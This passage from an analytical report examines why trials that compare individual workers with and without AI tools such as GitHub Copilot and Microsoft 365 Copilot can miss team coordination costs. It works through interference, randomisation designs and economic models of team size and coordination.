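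| Software flagged an annoyed customer | 9% | 41% longer | 0.93 lower |

Almost two-thirds of these chats involved a handoff from the AI agent to a person, and those chats took longer than they would have if a person had handled them from the start. When customers were annoyed, workers also replied more slowly and wrote less after taking over. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little chance of putting things right by then.

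The figures in the table come from matching similar chats, not from random assignment, so the chats that went wrong may have been harder to begin with. They also cover the whole chat, including the AI agent's failed attempt, so the worker's own time may have risen less or even fallen. In the randomized comparison, which covers all the standard questions, workers with the AI agent had chats that were 17% shorter and ratings that were 0.41 points lower.

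Even chats that the AI agent took no part in became 1.8% shorter and got slightly better ratings, apparently because workers had fewer other conversations to switch to. A study limited to the AI agent's own chats would have missed this gain.

### Software developers at three companies

Software developers share more of their work than support workers do. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed randomised trials at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. All three trials tested GitHub Copilot in 2022 and 2023, when it completed code but was not yet an agent.

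The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. The standard error in the table measures the uncertainty of the estimate, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of it.

| Company | Developers | Trial | Unit of random assignment | Change in pull requests (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | Some individuals, some whole teams | +27% (13) |
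| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | Individuals | +18% (19) |
| Manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | Teams, invited in waves | +54% (43) |
| Combined | 4,867 after exclusions | | | +26% (10) |

The combined result is the often-quoted 26% increase, with a confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft's result is clearly above zero on its own. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial after laying off many of the participants. The estimate from that trial was a 39% fall, with a standard error of 37 percentage points, and including it would lower the combined increase to 21%.

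The 26% is also the effect on developers who used Copilot because their company offered it, and many who were offered it did not use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the invited developers signed up in the first two weeks, and two more emails raised this to 42.5%. Across Microsoft and Accenture, developers offered Copilot completed about 5% more pull requests, whether or not they used it, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect in these data. The 5% would have mattered more to a manager deciding in 2023 whether to buy licences for a department, although Cui and colleagues point out that adoption grew later.

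The result here also depends on the method. When the researchers used a difference-in-differences comparison, like the one in the customer support study, instead of relying on random assignment, the combined gain was only 6%.

### What happened to the extra code

A count of pull requests measures the author's output but not the time spent by the reviewer, who is often a more senior developer. The METR trial also leaves out reviewers' time.

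Cui and colleagues looked at what happened to pull requests after submission, but only at Microsoft. The share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10%, from an average of 60%. They take this as a positive sign about quality. It may be, but it could also mean that reviewers with more to read approved pull requests more readily.

They found no clear change in the number of comments on each pull request, in conflicts with other people's changes or in the time before the code was merged into the main product. But these estimates are very imprecise. The time to merge appears 7% shorter, with a confidence interval from about 57% shorter to 43% longer. For comments, the interval runs from about a third fewer to more than three-quarters more. The data are therefore compatible with either much less work for reviewers or much more.

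Nobody measured the time spent on reviews. Even if each review took as long as before, 26% more pull requests would mean 26% more reviewing. At half an hour per review, 100 pull requests would take 50 hours of other people's time, and 126 would take 63 hours.

At Accenture, there were signs of extra repair work before code reached a reviewer. Developers with Copilot tried to compile their code, or turn it into a program that runs, nearly twice as often, and the share of successful attempts fell by 17%. Cui and colleagues suggest that developers may have been accepting suggestions and then compiling to find out whether the code worked. At Microsoft, the success rate did not clearly change.

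The pull request counts may indirectly reflect some of the time spent reviewing. If a whole team gets Copilot and its members review one another's code, more reviewing leaves them less time to write their own, so each completes fewer pull requests than they otherwise would. If only some members have it, colleagues in the control group do part of the extra reviewing. Microsoft's trial included both arrangements, but Cui and colleagues report a single combined estimate. The manufacturer assigned Copilot only by team, but its result is too uncertain to show whether extra reviewing lowered the counts.

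## Why comparing individuals misses coordination costs

If Copilot users create extra review work for colleagues in the control group, one participant's outcome depends on whether other participants have the tool. Statisticians call this interference, and economists often call it a spillover.

When interference is a cost that everyone on a team shares, comparing individuals can miss it completely, even with perfect randomisation and a huge sample.

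### What a study estimates and what a firm needs

Write a worker's outcome as Y(z, p). Here z is 1 if she has the tool and 0 if she doesn't, and p is the share of her team that has it, counting herself. A study that compares users with non-users in the same teams estimates

Y(1, p) − Y(0, p),

where p is whatever share of the team happened to have the tool at the time. A firm that is thinking of buying the tool for everybody needs a different number, the full-rollout effect, which is the difference between everyone having the tool and nobody having it:

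Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0).

The two expressions are equal if p doesn't affect anyone's output. This is the no-interference assumption, one half of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). The other half is that the tool comes in a single version, so that having it means the same thing for every worker. Under SUTVA, Y(z, p) simplifies to Y(z), and both expressions become Y(1) − Y(0).

A worker deciding whether to ask for a licence cares mostly about the individual comparison, because her choice doesn't affect whether her colleagues have the tool. Her employer needs to know the effect of a full rollout.

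### A worked example

Suppose that a worker's weekly output, in some convenient unit, is

Y = 100 + 15z − 10p.

The tool lets a worker produce 15 more units a week. But colleagues who have it send more drafts and messages, which everyone on the team has to read. If the whole team has the tool, this reading reduces each worker's weekly output by 10 units.

A researcher gives the tool to half of every team, so p is 0.5. Users produce 100 + 15 − 5 = 110 units and everyone else produces 100 − 5 = 95, so the researcher reports a gain of 15. When the firm then buys the tool for all its staff, each person produces 100 + 15 − 10 = 105 units, only 5 more than before the trial. The firm's gain is a third of the reported one, even though the researcher assigned the tool correctly and made no calculation error.

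During the trial, every worker in both groups loses five units to reading, so subtracting one group's average from the other's removes that cost from the result.

A difference-in-differences comparison has the same problem. If users go from 100 to 110 while non-users go from 100 to 95, the estimate is again 15 (10 minus −5). The fall among non-users is the coordination cost, but the method subtracts it as if it were background change, such as a slow season. The fall alone wouldn't reveal its cause, because a slow season would look the same. A bigger trial wouldn't help either, since more teams would only bring the estimate closer to 15.

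The comparison also misses savings in coordination. If the last term is positive instead of negative, then Y = 100 + 15z + 10p. Perhaps colleagues with the tool write clearer handover notes, which saves time for everyone who reads them. In the trial, users now produce 120 units and non-users 105, so the researcher again reports a difference of 15. Full rollout would raise output from 100 to 125, a gain of 25.

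The coordination cost could also exceed the benefit. If the term were −20p instead of −10p, full rollout would lower everyone's output to 95, yet the trial would still show a gain of 15. Each worker would probably still want the tool, because most of the cost of her using it would fall on her colleagues.

The example is a simple version of a statistical model in *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (Cai, Pouget-Abadie and Airoldi, 2022). In the model, a person's outcome is α + βz + γρ, where z is 1 if the person has the treatment and 0 if not, ρ is the share of that person's contacts who have it, and α, β and γ differ from person to person. The paper proves that the full-rollout effect is the average β plus the average γ. An experiment that treats the same share of every group and compares users with non-users recovers only the average β.

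Real coordination costs may not follow a straight line, though assuming one makes the cancellation easier to see. The first few colleagues with the tool may cause most of the extra reading, or the tool may help its users more when their colleagues have it too.

### An office trial in which few colleagues had the tool

The share p can be very low in practice. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms, run between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to email, documents and video meetings. Each firm could buy only 300 licences, so the median worker had just one close colleague with the tool, or 11.9% of her close colleagues.

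Workers who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a fall of 31%. Their time in meetings did not clearly change, even though meetings were where people used Copilot most. Dillon and colleagues think this is because a worker can change how she handles her inbox on her own, but needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. They also consider that people may have used the time saved in meetings to get more done in them.

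Regular Copilot users did save some time on coordination. They spent less time reading email, which is largely a part of working with other people. Documents they wrote with at least one colleague were also finished about three days sooner, from an average of twelve days, while documents with a single author showed no clear change. A trial that compares individuals can detect these savings because they go to the user or to her own document. But if Copilot had led its users to send longer emails, the comparison would have missed the extra reading, because it would have fallen on colleagues in both groups.

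Dillon and colleagues looked for team effects by comparing workers whose share of close colleagues with Copilot was above the median with those below it. They found no significant difference in Copilot's effects between the two groups. But they point out that even in the above-median group, only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had Copilot on average, so the trial may have been unable to detect team effects.

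Splitting the results into high-share and low-share teams has another weakness, which a higher share of users would not have fixed. In the worked example, users outperform non-users by 15 units whether 10% or 90% of the team has the tool, so comparing the gaps would show no difference, however large the coordination cost. The split can detect only changes in how much the tool helps its user. To find a cost that everyone bears, researchers would have to compare non-users in high-share teams with non-users in low-share teams. The share did not vary randomly in the study by Dillon and colleagues, so teams with many licences may have differed from the rest in other ways.

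### Four other omissions

People often confuse interference with several other gaps in studies that compare individuals. These gaps need separate remedies, and a design that deals with interference may fix none of them.

Some of the people who spend time on coordination are not in the study. Microsoft requires at least one colleague to approve each pull request, and Cui and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that 36% of Microsoft developers review code several times a day. At Accenture, where developers often change a client's live software, each pull request goes through several stages of review. Extra reviewing by developers in the trial is a form of interference, but if a manager outside the trial does it, her lost hours don't appear in the data. Randomising whole teams would not add those hours to the data unless somebody also recorded the manager's time.

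Researchers may also measure the outcome before anyone has combined the separate pieces of work. A study could count all three drafts of the bus report as finished early, before anybody noticed that they used different passenger figures. Research on scientists has a similar problem. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2026), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, note that most earlier evidence of higher output came from preprints, which are papers that researchers post before formal peer review. They count published journal articles instead, which measures output at a later stage but still leaves out the reviewers' hours.

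Most trials also hold roles and workflows fixed. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse seven experiments in which an online retailer added AI and kept prices, other inputs and the rest of the workflow unchanged. This is a good way to isolate the AI's effect, but a trial that keeps every job as it was can't show the savings from removing a handoff, so it can make AI look less useful than it is. In the office trial, workers with Copilot did not become the main author of noticeably more documents, and Dillon and colleagues write that hardly any companies had plans in 2023 to reorganise work around AI.

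Finally, a trial can end before the team's shared knowledge has had time to change. In *Transforming Software Development with Generative AI*, Ulfsnes, Moe and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 people who build software and found that engineers were asking AI for help instead of their co-workers, which affected how the team learned. Co-workers benefit immediately from fewer interruptions, but if the team gradually loses track of who knows what, it may not notice for a year. The office trial lasted six months, and none of the retail experiments lasted much more than two. Interviews with 13 people can show that people have stopped asking one another for help, but can't measure how much the team loses as a result.

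### When each person runs several agents

So far z has been either 0 or 1, so a developer who runs one AI agent and a developer who runs ten both have z = 1. Treating them alike violates the other part of SUTVA, the assumption that everyone with the tool receives the same treatment.

The example can count agents instead. Let k be the number of agents a worker runs, m the average number per person on her team, and Y = 100 + 6k − 4m her output. If half of each team runs three agents and the other half runs none, m is 1.5. Users produce 100 + 18 − 6 = 112 units and the others 94, so a researcher would report a gain of 18 units, or six per agent. If everyone ran three agents, each worker would produce 106 units, a gain of only two per agent. A worker who goes by the study has good reason to start a fourth agent and a fifth, though most of what she gains comes out of her colleagues' time.

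An individual comparison counts the time a worker spends on her own agents, because that time reduces her output, but it misses the costs her agents impose on other people and their agents. One worker with twelve agents and three workers with four each might need similar total amounts of coordination, but an individual comparison would count much more of it in the first case.

Agents also make it harder to keep a control group separate, because many of them work in files and message channels that the whole team uses. A colleague who has no agents may still have to read, reuse or repair what somebody else's agent left there.

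### Randomising whole teams

Experiments can measure coordination costs, but not if they give AI tools to only some members of each team and compare them with the rest.

One solution is to assign the tool at random to whole teams instead of individuals, so that either everybody on a team gets it or nobody does. Statisticians call this cluster randomisation. In the worked example, teams with the tool average 105 units per person and teams without it average 100, so the researcher finds the full-rollout effect of 5 units per person.

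Another design, called randomised saturation, varies the share of each team that gets the tool. The researcher randomly assigns each team a share, such as 0%, 25% or 75%, and then randomly picks the members who get the tool. Cai and colleagues credit this two-step method to a 2008 paper by Hudgens and Halloran. In the worked example, it would give the following averages.

| Share of the team with the tool | Users' output | Non-users' output | Gap | Team average |
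|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 25% | 112.5 | 97.5 | 15 | 101.25 |
| 50% | 110 | 95 | 15 | 102.5 |
| 75% | 107.5 | 92.5 | 15 | 103.75 |
| 100% | 105 | – | – | 105 |

In every row, the gap between users and non-users is 15. The columns show the cost, because output falls for both groups as more of their colleagues get the tool. Testing several shares of colleagues with the tool also shows whether the cost builds up steadily or arrives all at once, which an all-or-nothing trial can't show.

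Researchers who vary the share of users between teams still have to account for it in the analysis. Suppose the share is 25% in half of the teams and 75% in the other half. Comparing all users with all non-users, regardless of team, gives a difference of 12.5 units, still far from the full-rollout effect of 5. Cai and colleagues show that this simple comparison moves closer to the full-rollout effect as the shares vary more between teams, provided that people interact mainly within their own team.

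That condition can fail when workers deal with people on other teams. In the worked example, if 40% of the people a worker deals with belong to other teams and half of all teams get the tool, comparing whole teams gives 9 units instead of 5. Workers in the control teams still receive some of the extra drafts, and workers in the treated teams receive fewer than they would under full rollout. The researcher then needs to randomise larger groups, such as departments, but a firm has fewer of them.

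Studies of teams need far more people than studies of individuals. Teammates share a manager, a project and deadlines, so their results tend to be similar, and a researcher learns less from six people on one team than from six people on six different teams. A standard rule is to multiply the sample size by 1 + (n − 1)r, where n is the size of the team and r is the correlation between teammates' outcomes. For teams of six and a correlation of 0.2, the sample has to double.

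The effect may also be smaller. The sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so finding an effect of 5 units as reliably as one of 15 takes nine times as many people. Combined with the earlier factor of two, that makes 18 times as many. If 200 people are enough for the individual comparison, the team comparison needs about 3,600, or 600 teams of six. The correlation and the effects here are invented, but the order of magnitude helps explain why researchers so often randomise individuals.

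Varying the share leaves fewer teams in each condition. Cai and colleagues find that when interference is present, the most precise design may be neither equal shares nor all-or-nothing. The best design depends on how much people and teams differ, which researchers rarely know beforehand.

Randomizing whole teams is also difficult in practice. Firms in the office trial had to assign at least 50 licences at random, and 50 would equip only six teams of eight. Microsoft ended its Copilot trial early because developers in the control group were asking for access, and withholding a popular tool from a whole team may be harder than withholding it from a few individuals.

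Switching the same team back and forth between working with AI and working without it would need fewer teams than comparing separate ones. However, *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) reports that exposure to AI changed how people talked, paid attention and related to one another after the AI was removed. If so, the weeks without AI are not a clean baseline once a team has used it.

Some companies have already randomised teams. According to Cui and colleagues, Microsoft assigned Copilot by team for 1,130 developers, in teams averaging 6.2 people, and individually for another 616. The manufacturer gave its 432 teams access in six weekly waves. If these developers had behaved like the workers in the example, the individual assignments would have shown a gain of 15 and the team assignments a gain of 5. A combined estimate would fall between the two and measure neither effect exactly.

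Comparing the two parts of Microsoft's trial would test for interference, but the result would probably be inconclusive. The standard error for the whole trial was already 13 percentage points, and the estimate for each part would be noisier. Take-up was also low, so even in teams where everyone had access, the share who used Copilot stayed well below 100%.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to choose the unit they randomise based on how participants affect one another, and to randomise groups where effects are likely to spread. It describes this interference as neglected in earlier standards. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

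### Checking for interference

Researchers who can't randomise groups can at least consider how much interference is likely to distort their results. In the retail experiments, for instance, customers could have affected one another if purchases by people with the AI features changed the search results that everyone else saw, or if customers told their friends about the features. Fang and colleagues estimate that customers who had an AI feature and bought something made up less than 3% of the platform's active shoppers during each experiment. The figure is rough because they did not know the exact number of users. They add that most of the experiments were short and that most of the AI worked in the background, where few customers would have noticed it.

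Because so few people were treated, the control group was probably close to what it would have been without any AI. This supports treating the reported effects as estimates for a small trial. They ranged from no detectable change in sales to a 16.3% increase.

Even when few people have the tool, the gap between users and non-users does not measure the effect of full rollout. In the worked example, if 3% of a team has the tool, non-users produce 99.7 units and users 114.7. The control group has hardly changed, but the gap is still 15 units, while full rollout would add only 5. Fang and colleagues say that the long-run effect depends partly on whether competitors also adopt AI, which could cancel some of the gain.

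Filimonovic and colleagues followed 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2019 to 2025. They classified researchers as AI-assisted writers if their titles and abstracts used more words that suggest AI use after ChatGPT's release than before, and matched each of them with a similar researcher who showed no such change. Relative to their matches, the AI-assisted writers published 72% more in 2025 than in 2022.

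Many researchers in the matched comparison group had written papers with AI-assisted writers. They may have received cleaner drafts, or had co-authors who finished their share of the work sooner. If this raised their output, it narrowed the gap between the groups and made the estimated effect too small. Filimonovic and colleagues therefore dropped comparison researchers who, before ChatGPT's release, had worked with someone who later wrote with AI, and matched the groups again. The estimate rose to 81%. It rose to 88% when they dropped everyone who had such a co-author at any time during the seven years.

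A helpful spillover would produce this pattern. In the version of the worked example with +10p, non-users on a half-treated team produce 105 units, and users produce 15 more than that. The same users produce 20 more than people on a team where nobody has the tool, who produce 100. That difference is closer to the full-rollout effect of 25.

But researchers who have never written with an AI-assisted writer are probably less well connected in general, and might have fallen behind anyway. Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge this and call the exercise suggestive. It's also hard to tell who was using AI, because any of a joint paper's authors may have written its text. When Filimonovic and colleagues classified people only by their solo papers, the effect for 2025 was 52%, though for a rather different set of researchers.

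Excluding co-authors from the comparison does not remove effects that reach every researcher. If journals publish a roughly fixed number of articles, one researcher's extra paper may displace a stranger's. The measured gain would then be larger than the gain if everyone wrote with AI, and even authors with no connection to each other would be affected.

The individual studies can still be right about what happens when one more person gets the tool. How far that differs from the effect of full rollout depends on how much people's work is connected. Customer support workers mostly work separately, so p hardly matters, and the 15% gain is a reasonable guide to what a company would get by giving everyone the assistant. A team of developers who review one another's code all day could see the same 15% gain in an individual trial but gain much less, or more, from full rollout.

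## Models of how coordination limits joint output

The worked example of the office tool assumed a loss of ten units a week from colleagues' drafts without explaining why. Software engineers and economists were writing about where such losses come from, and how they grow with team size, long before AI agents existed. Their models help show what a study would have to measure, though a firm can't use them to predict how much time it will lose.

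### Counting pairs

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) drew on his years managing OS/360, an IBM operating system that was late and cost several times its estimate. He objected to planning in "man-months" because three people working for four months cost as much as twelve people working for one month, but rarely get the same amount done. People and months are interchangeable only when the workers don't need to communicate, as in picking cotton.

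When people working on a shared task need to communicate, they spend extra effort on training newcomers and coordinating with each other. Training grows in proportion to the number of people, because each newcomer has to learn the goals, the technology and the plan. Communication between members can grow much faster. If each part of the work needs separate coordination with every other part, n people have n(n − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate. Doubling a team from five people to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45.

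Brooks gives the example of three programmers with a four-month job who take two months to finish the first quarter. Their manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them, which uses up three person-months that nobody planned for, and the team has to divide the work again into five parts. After that month, the five people have one month left to do more than seven person-months of work, so the project is about as late as it would have been without the newcomers. This is the reasoning behind Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which he introduced as an outrageous oversimplification.

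Joel Aron of IBM studied nine large systems and found that each programmer produced about 10,000 instructions a year on systems with very few interactions among programmers and system parts, 5,000 on those with some, and 1,500 on those with many. The systems with many interactions were probably also harder to write, so coordination can't explain the whole gap.

The number of pairs often overstates how much coordination a team needs, because most pairs in a large team have little to discuss. In a strict hierarchy, everyone except the head reports to one person, so ten people have 9 links instead of 45. Brooks considered this tree a rough approximation at best, since people also need to talk across it. He favoured a related proposal by Harlan Mills for teams of ten, in which one "surgeon" designs and writes the program while the others support him. A project of 200 people then has 20 surgeons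 to coordinate, or 190 pairs instead of 19,900.

Another way to cut links is to divide the product into modules. David Parnas argued that programmers work best if they know how their part connects to the others but not how the others work inside. The OS/360 project instead gave every programmer all its documents. Within six months each copy was five feet thick, with some 150 pages of changes a day to file. Even so, Brooks warned in 1975 that relying on perfectly defined connections was a recipe for disaster, but in the 1995 edition he wrote that Parnas had been right.

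When a team uses AI agents, the number of links to coordinate depends on which participants interact. Three colleagues with four agents each make 15 participants, who could form 105 pairs. If every agent deals only with its owner, there are 15 links, 12 between people and agents and three between people. Once the agents read and change the same files, the number rises towards 105.

### How finely to divide the work

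Brooks mostly asked how to run a project that needs many people, whereas Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, asked how far a team should divide its work. (This is the economist Gary Becker, not the Becker of the METR trial.) They thought that the cost of coordinating specialists limits specialisation more often than the size of the market, which Adam Smith had argued was the main limit.

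In their model, a team of n people divides a set of tasks equally, and

net output per member = B(n) − C(n).

B is what each member produces before coordination costs are subtracted. It rises with n because people who concentrate on fewer tasks get better at them. C is the coordination cost per member, which also rises with n. The team should keep adding specialists until one more would add as much to C as to B. C is broader than the coordination cost in this report, since it includes shirking and haggling over shares as well as misunderstandings.

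Most paediatricians, for instance, don't specialise in a single childhood disease. They would learn more if they did, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. Cancer and liver disease are exceptions because they take so much knowledge to treat. Becker and Murphy also ask why the pin factories in Smith's England didn't merge and specialise further. If coordinating the merged workforce would have cost more than the extra specialisation gained, coordination limited specialisation even in Smith's own example.

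When AI makes coordination easier, each person can end up losing more output to it. As an invented example, suppose each member of a team of n people produces B = 10√n units and loses C = n units to coordination. Net output per member is highest in a team of 25, where each member produces 50 units and loses 25. If AI halves the loss at every team size, so that C = n/2, the best team grows to 100, and each member produces 100 units and loses 50. Each person now loses twice as much to coordination because the team has grown to divide its work more finely. So if meetings and messages increase after a firm adopts AI, this doesn't prove that AI has made coordination harder.

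The model also allows for smaller teams when people can easily acquire a second skill. Becker and Murphy point out that some economists take law degrees so they don't have to coordinate with a lawyer. Fewer health economists become doctors, because a medical degree costs much more. If an AI tool gives a person a passable second skill at almost no cost, a team gains less from having two specialists, and a smaller team may do better.

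### Competence and coordination as separate abilities

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, built a model for firms that employ people, AI agents or both. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, separate competence, which raises output per worker by the same proportion at any size, from coordination, which governs how output per worker changes as the firm grows. In the example that introduces the model, a firm of m workers produces total output F, and output per worker is

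F/m = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^y × 1/(1+m).

L is competence. In the example, the work needs both coding and writing, and L is an average of the team's skill in each, weighted heavily towards the weaker skill. A coder who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing has an L of 1.8.

The second term is the gain from dividing the work. It rises from 2.4 for one person to 4.5 for six, then levels off below 5.8. The third is the gain from building on colleagues' work. The last term represents attention, which each person has to split among more colleagues as the team grows. Together, the last two terms equal (1+m)^(y−1), where y is the members' average coordination ability. If y is below 1, this value shrinks as the team grows.

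Output per worker therefore rises at first, peaks and then falls. The peak is at

m* = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1.

When y is 0.75, the best team size is 1.75/0.25 − 1, or 6. This size does not depend on L, so a team should stay the same size even if all its members become twice as good at their tasks.

With these numbers, a coder working alone produces 3.6 units, six coders together produce 5.0 each, and twelve together produce 4.8 each, so twelve coders produce more as two teams of six. Replacing half of the coders with writers, who score 1 in coding and 9 in writing, raises L from 1.8 to 5 and output to 13.8 per person, although no individual's skills have improved.

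The coordinator scores 1 in coding and 1 in writing, so she comes last on any test that people take alone, and by herself she would produce about 2.4 units. But her coordination ability is 0.97, against 0.75 for the specialists. If she joins three coders and three writers, the team's total output rises from 82.7 to 91.0 units. This increase of 8.3 units is about three and a half times what she could produce alone. By the same formula, someone equally weak at coding and writing but with ordinary coordination ability would add only 2.6 units.

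An experiment that timed each person on a task would rank her last and capture none of this. Output per head would also mislead a manager, because it falls from 13.8 to 13.0 when she joins.

The formula can also combine an individual gain with a coordination loss. In a hypothetical example, not taken from Imas and colleagues, a firm replaces two members of a six-person team with AI agents. Competence rises by 15%, but the agents have a coordination ability of 0.60, so the team's average, y, falls from 0.75 to 0.70. Output per member changes by a factor of 1.15 × 7^(−0.05), or about 1.04, so it rises by about 4% instead of 15%. In a team of 20, the same changes in competence and y would lower output per member by about 1%. If y had instead risen to 0.80 in the team of six, output per member would have risen by 27%.

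Nobody knows whether a drop of 0.05 in y is realistic. Because y is a single number that stands for waiting, reviewing, misunderstanding and everything else, it doesn't show how much time each one takes. Imas and colleagues themselves call the formula a little "ad hoc", and it lowers output even for a person who works alone. Their general results rest on weaker assumptions, and they present these results as scenarios rather than forecasts.

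In one scenario, AI agents become better than every person at coding and writing but remain about as good at coordination as the average person. A firm with only AI agents still works best with about seven of them. Human specialists earned more than human coordinators before AI, but coordinators now earn more because they can make a team of very capable agents more productive. In another scenario, the agents' coordination ability rises above 1. Each added agent then makes the others more productive, so a firm has no best size, and one huge firm of AI agents can take over a large market.

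### More output to fit together

Imas and colleagues treat people and agents alike, as members of one firm. *The Novelty Bottleneck* keeps them apart and counts only human time. If n people, each with their own agents, share a job, the time to finish is

T(n) = cE/n + βn + γτn.

E is the size of the job, measured in decisions. The human effort per decision is c, which covers telling the agents what to do, checking the result and correcting it. Better agents lower c, but the paper assumes that it stays above zero as long as some decisions are new to the agents. People also need to keep checking because errors accumulate over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get through 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. Each person's share of the effort is cE/n, so this first term falls as people join.

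The other two terms rise with every person who joins. β is the effort of keeping two people's intentions consistent. γ is the effort of integrating their work, and τ is how fast a person with agents produces material, compared with a person alone. Agents that make everybody ten times as fast also leave ten times as much to fit together. A second formula gives the total human effort, and it uses Brooks's pair count:

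H(n) = cE + (β + γτ) × n(n − 1)/2.

The time T is shortest when n = √(cE/(β + γτ)). The paper's worked example is a job of 5,000 decisions with β = 0.5.

| Agents | Human effort per decision (c) | Integration (γτ) | Best team size | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic, 2× output | 0.5 | 0.2 | 60 | 84 |
| Strong, 5× output | 0.2 | 0.5 | 32 | 63 |
| Frontier, 10× output | 0.1 | 1.0 | 18 | 55 |

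Human effort per decision falls by 90%, but the job takes only 45% less time. The paper concludes that firms should move to smaller, more independent teams.

The best team size in this table shrinks mostly because there is less human work to divide. With frontier agents, that alone would reduce it to 32 people, and integration overhead reduces it further to 18.

If a firm gives everyone frontier agents but keeps all 100 people, the formula for T predicts that the job will take 155 units of time, compared with 100 without AI. This probably overstates the delay, because the formula for T assigns each person about twice as much coordination work as an equal share of H would. With equal shares, the job still takes about 6% longer than without AI, even though each individual is ten times as productive. The model predicts a large benefit from AI if the firm also reorganises. With 18 people instead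 of 100, the same formula for H gives a 90% fall in total human effort, from about 7,500 units to 730.

All the values in the table are assumptions. The paper sets integration at zero for the team without AI, which slightly favours that team. It also counts every pair, as if nobody had divided the job into modules. It names conditions under which c could fall much further, such as automatic tests replacing human checking or agents learning during a job.

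### Why AI might make coordination cheaper

*The Novelty Bottleneck* assumes that agents add to the material people have to integrate but do none of the integrating. It is also reasonable to assume that agents do some of that work.

Imas and colleagues give three reasons why human organisations stop gaining from size. People have limited attention and memory. Much of what they know is hard to put into words, so they pass on only an incomplete summary when they hand over work. They also have their own careers to look after. Copies of one AI model might avoid all three problems. The copies process information in the same way, can pass on their complete working state, including every file and intermediate step, and can be given the same goal by developers.

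If the agents working on the bus report had shared their full working state, they would all have counted return tickets the same way, and nobody would have had to recalculate the costs.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, goes furthest in this direction. It argues that the obstacles to unlimited growth "seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI", and that developers could design agents that don't shirk and so need no monitoring. That would remove a large part of what Becker and Murphy counted as coordination cost. Koh also co-wrote *Organizing Intelligence*, which is more cautious and notes that teams of agents have coordinated badly in tests so far.

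Even when agents can coordinate with each other more easily, some of the work still needs people. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) models managers who spend some of their time on each subordinate. AI reduces the routine part of that time, but some decisions still need a person, so the time per subordinate can't fall below a minimum. If each worker takes 10% of a manager's time today, the manager can supervise ten. If the minimum is 4%, the manager can supervise at most 25, however good the AI becomes. The number can grow without limit only if the minimum is zero.

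*The Headless Firm* (2026) points out that AI can favour larger firms by cutting the cost of coordinating inside a company, but it can also favour smaller ones by cutting the cost of buying from other companies, for example through marketplaces where agents trade with each other.

### The assumptions that decide

In all of the models, easier coordination makes larger teams worthwhile. Their predictions differ when AI makes each person more productive but leaves coordination unchanged, which is the situation most experiments on individuals resemble.

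| Model | Effect on the best team size | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and Murphy | Larger | Coordination costs a set amount of output, which a more productive team can better afford |
| Imas and colleagues | None, for the same mix of members | Coordination takes a percentage of output |
| *The Novelty Bottleneck* | Smaller | The job has a fixed size, so it needs fewer people, and faster people produce more to integrate |

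Much of this depends on whether there is more work to do. A team that has to deliver one report on a bus service has a fixed job, so it needs fewer members if they work faster. A company that can sell as much software as it writes is closer to the first two models.

Under the formula for T, the best team size for a fixed job depends on the ratio of human effort per decision to coordination effort, c/(β + γτ). If AI cuts c to a tenth, a team of 100 remains the best size only if β + γτ also falls to a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.05. The job then takes 10 units of time instead of 100, so the project gets the full individual gain. If β + γτ falls by less, the project gets only part of it.

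The outcome therefore depends a good deal on who integrates the work. If agents can merge the drafts and find the mismatches themselves, γ could fall faster than τ rises. If a person has to read everything before it goes out, γ probably can't fall that fast, because people don't read ten times as fast. Copies of one model in one company can also share working state more easily than agents from different suppliers, or agents whose owners may not show each other their files.

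None of these papers estimates its coordination terms from a real team of people and agents. Firm size is a poor substitute for such an estimate. Both *Organizing Intelligence* and *The Novelty Bottleneck* cite small AI-based start-ups as consistent with their predictions, but the first model includes agents in a firm's size. A start-up with five employees and 200 agents is therefore large in that model, though it is small if only employees are counted. Imas and colleagues recommend that researchers record both counts, and that developers test how output changes as they add identical agents with the same computing power each.

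## Experiments that measure teams and shared work

Most experiments on AI cannot provide realistic values for the coordination terms in these models, because the participants work alone. A few research groups have instead put people in teams or recorded how they communicate with colleagues.

### One person with AI against a pair

At Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, new products usually start with a very small team that includes someone from research and development (R&D) and someone from the commercial side. Senior executives told researchers that these teams had trouble coordinating because the two sides struggled to find time to meet and their departments had different cultures. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help. The article came out in June 2026, but the experiment ran from May to July 2024, with GPT-4 and later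 GPT-4o.

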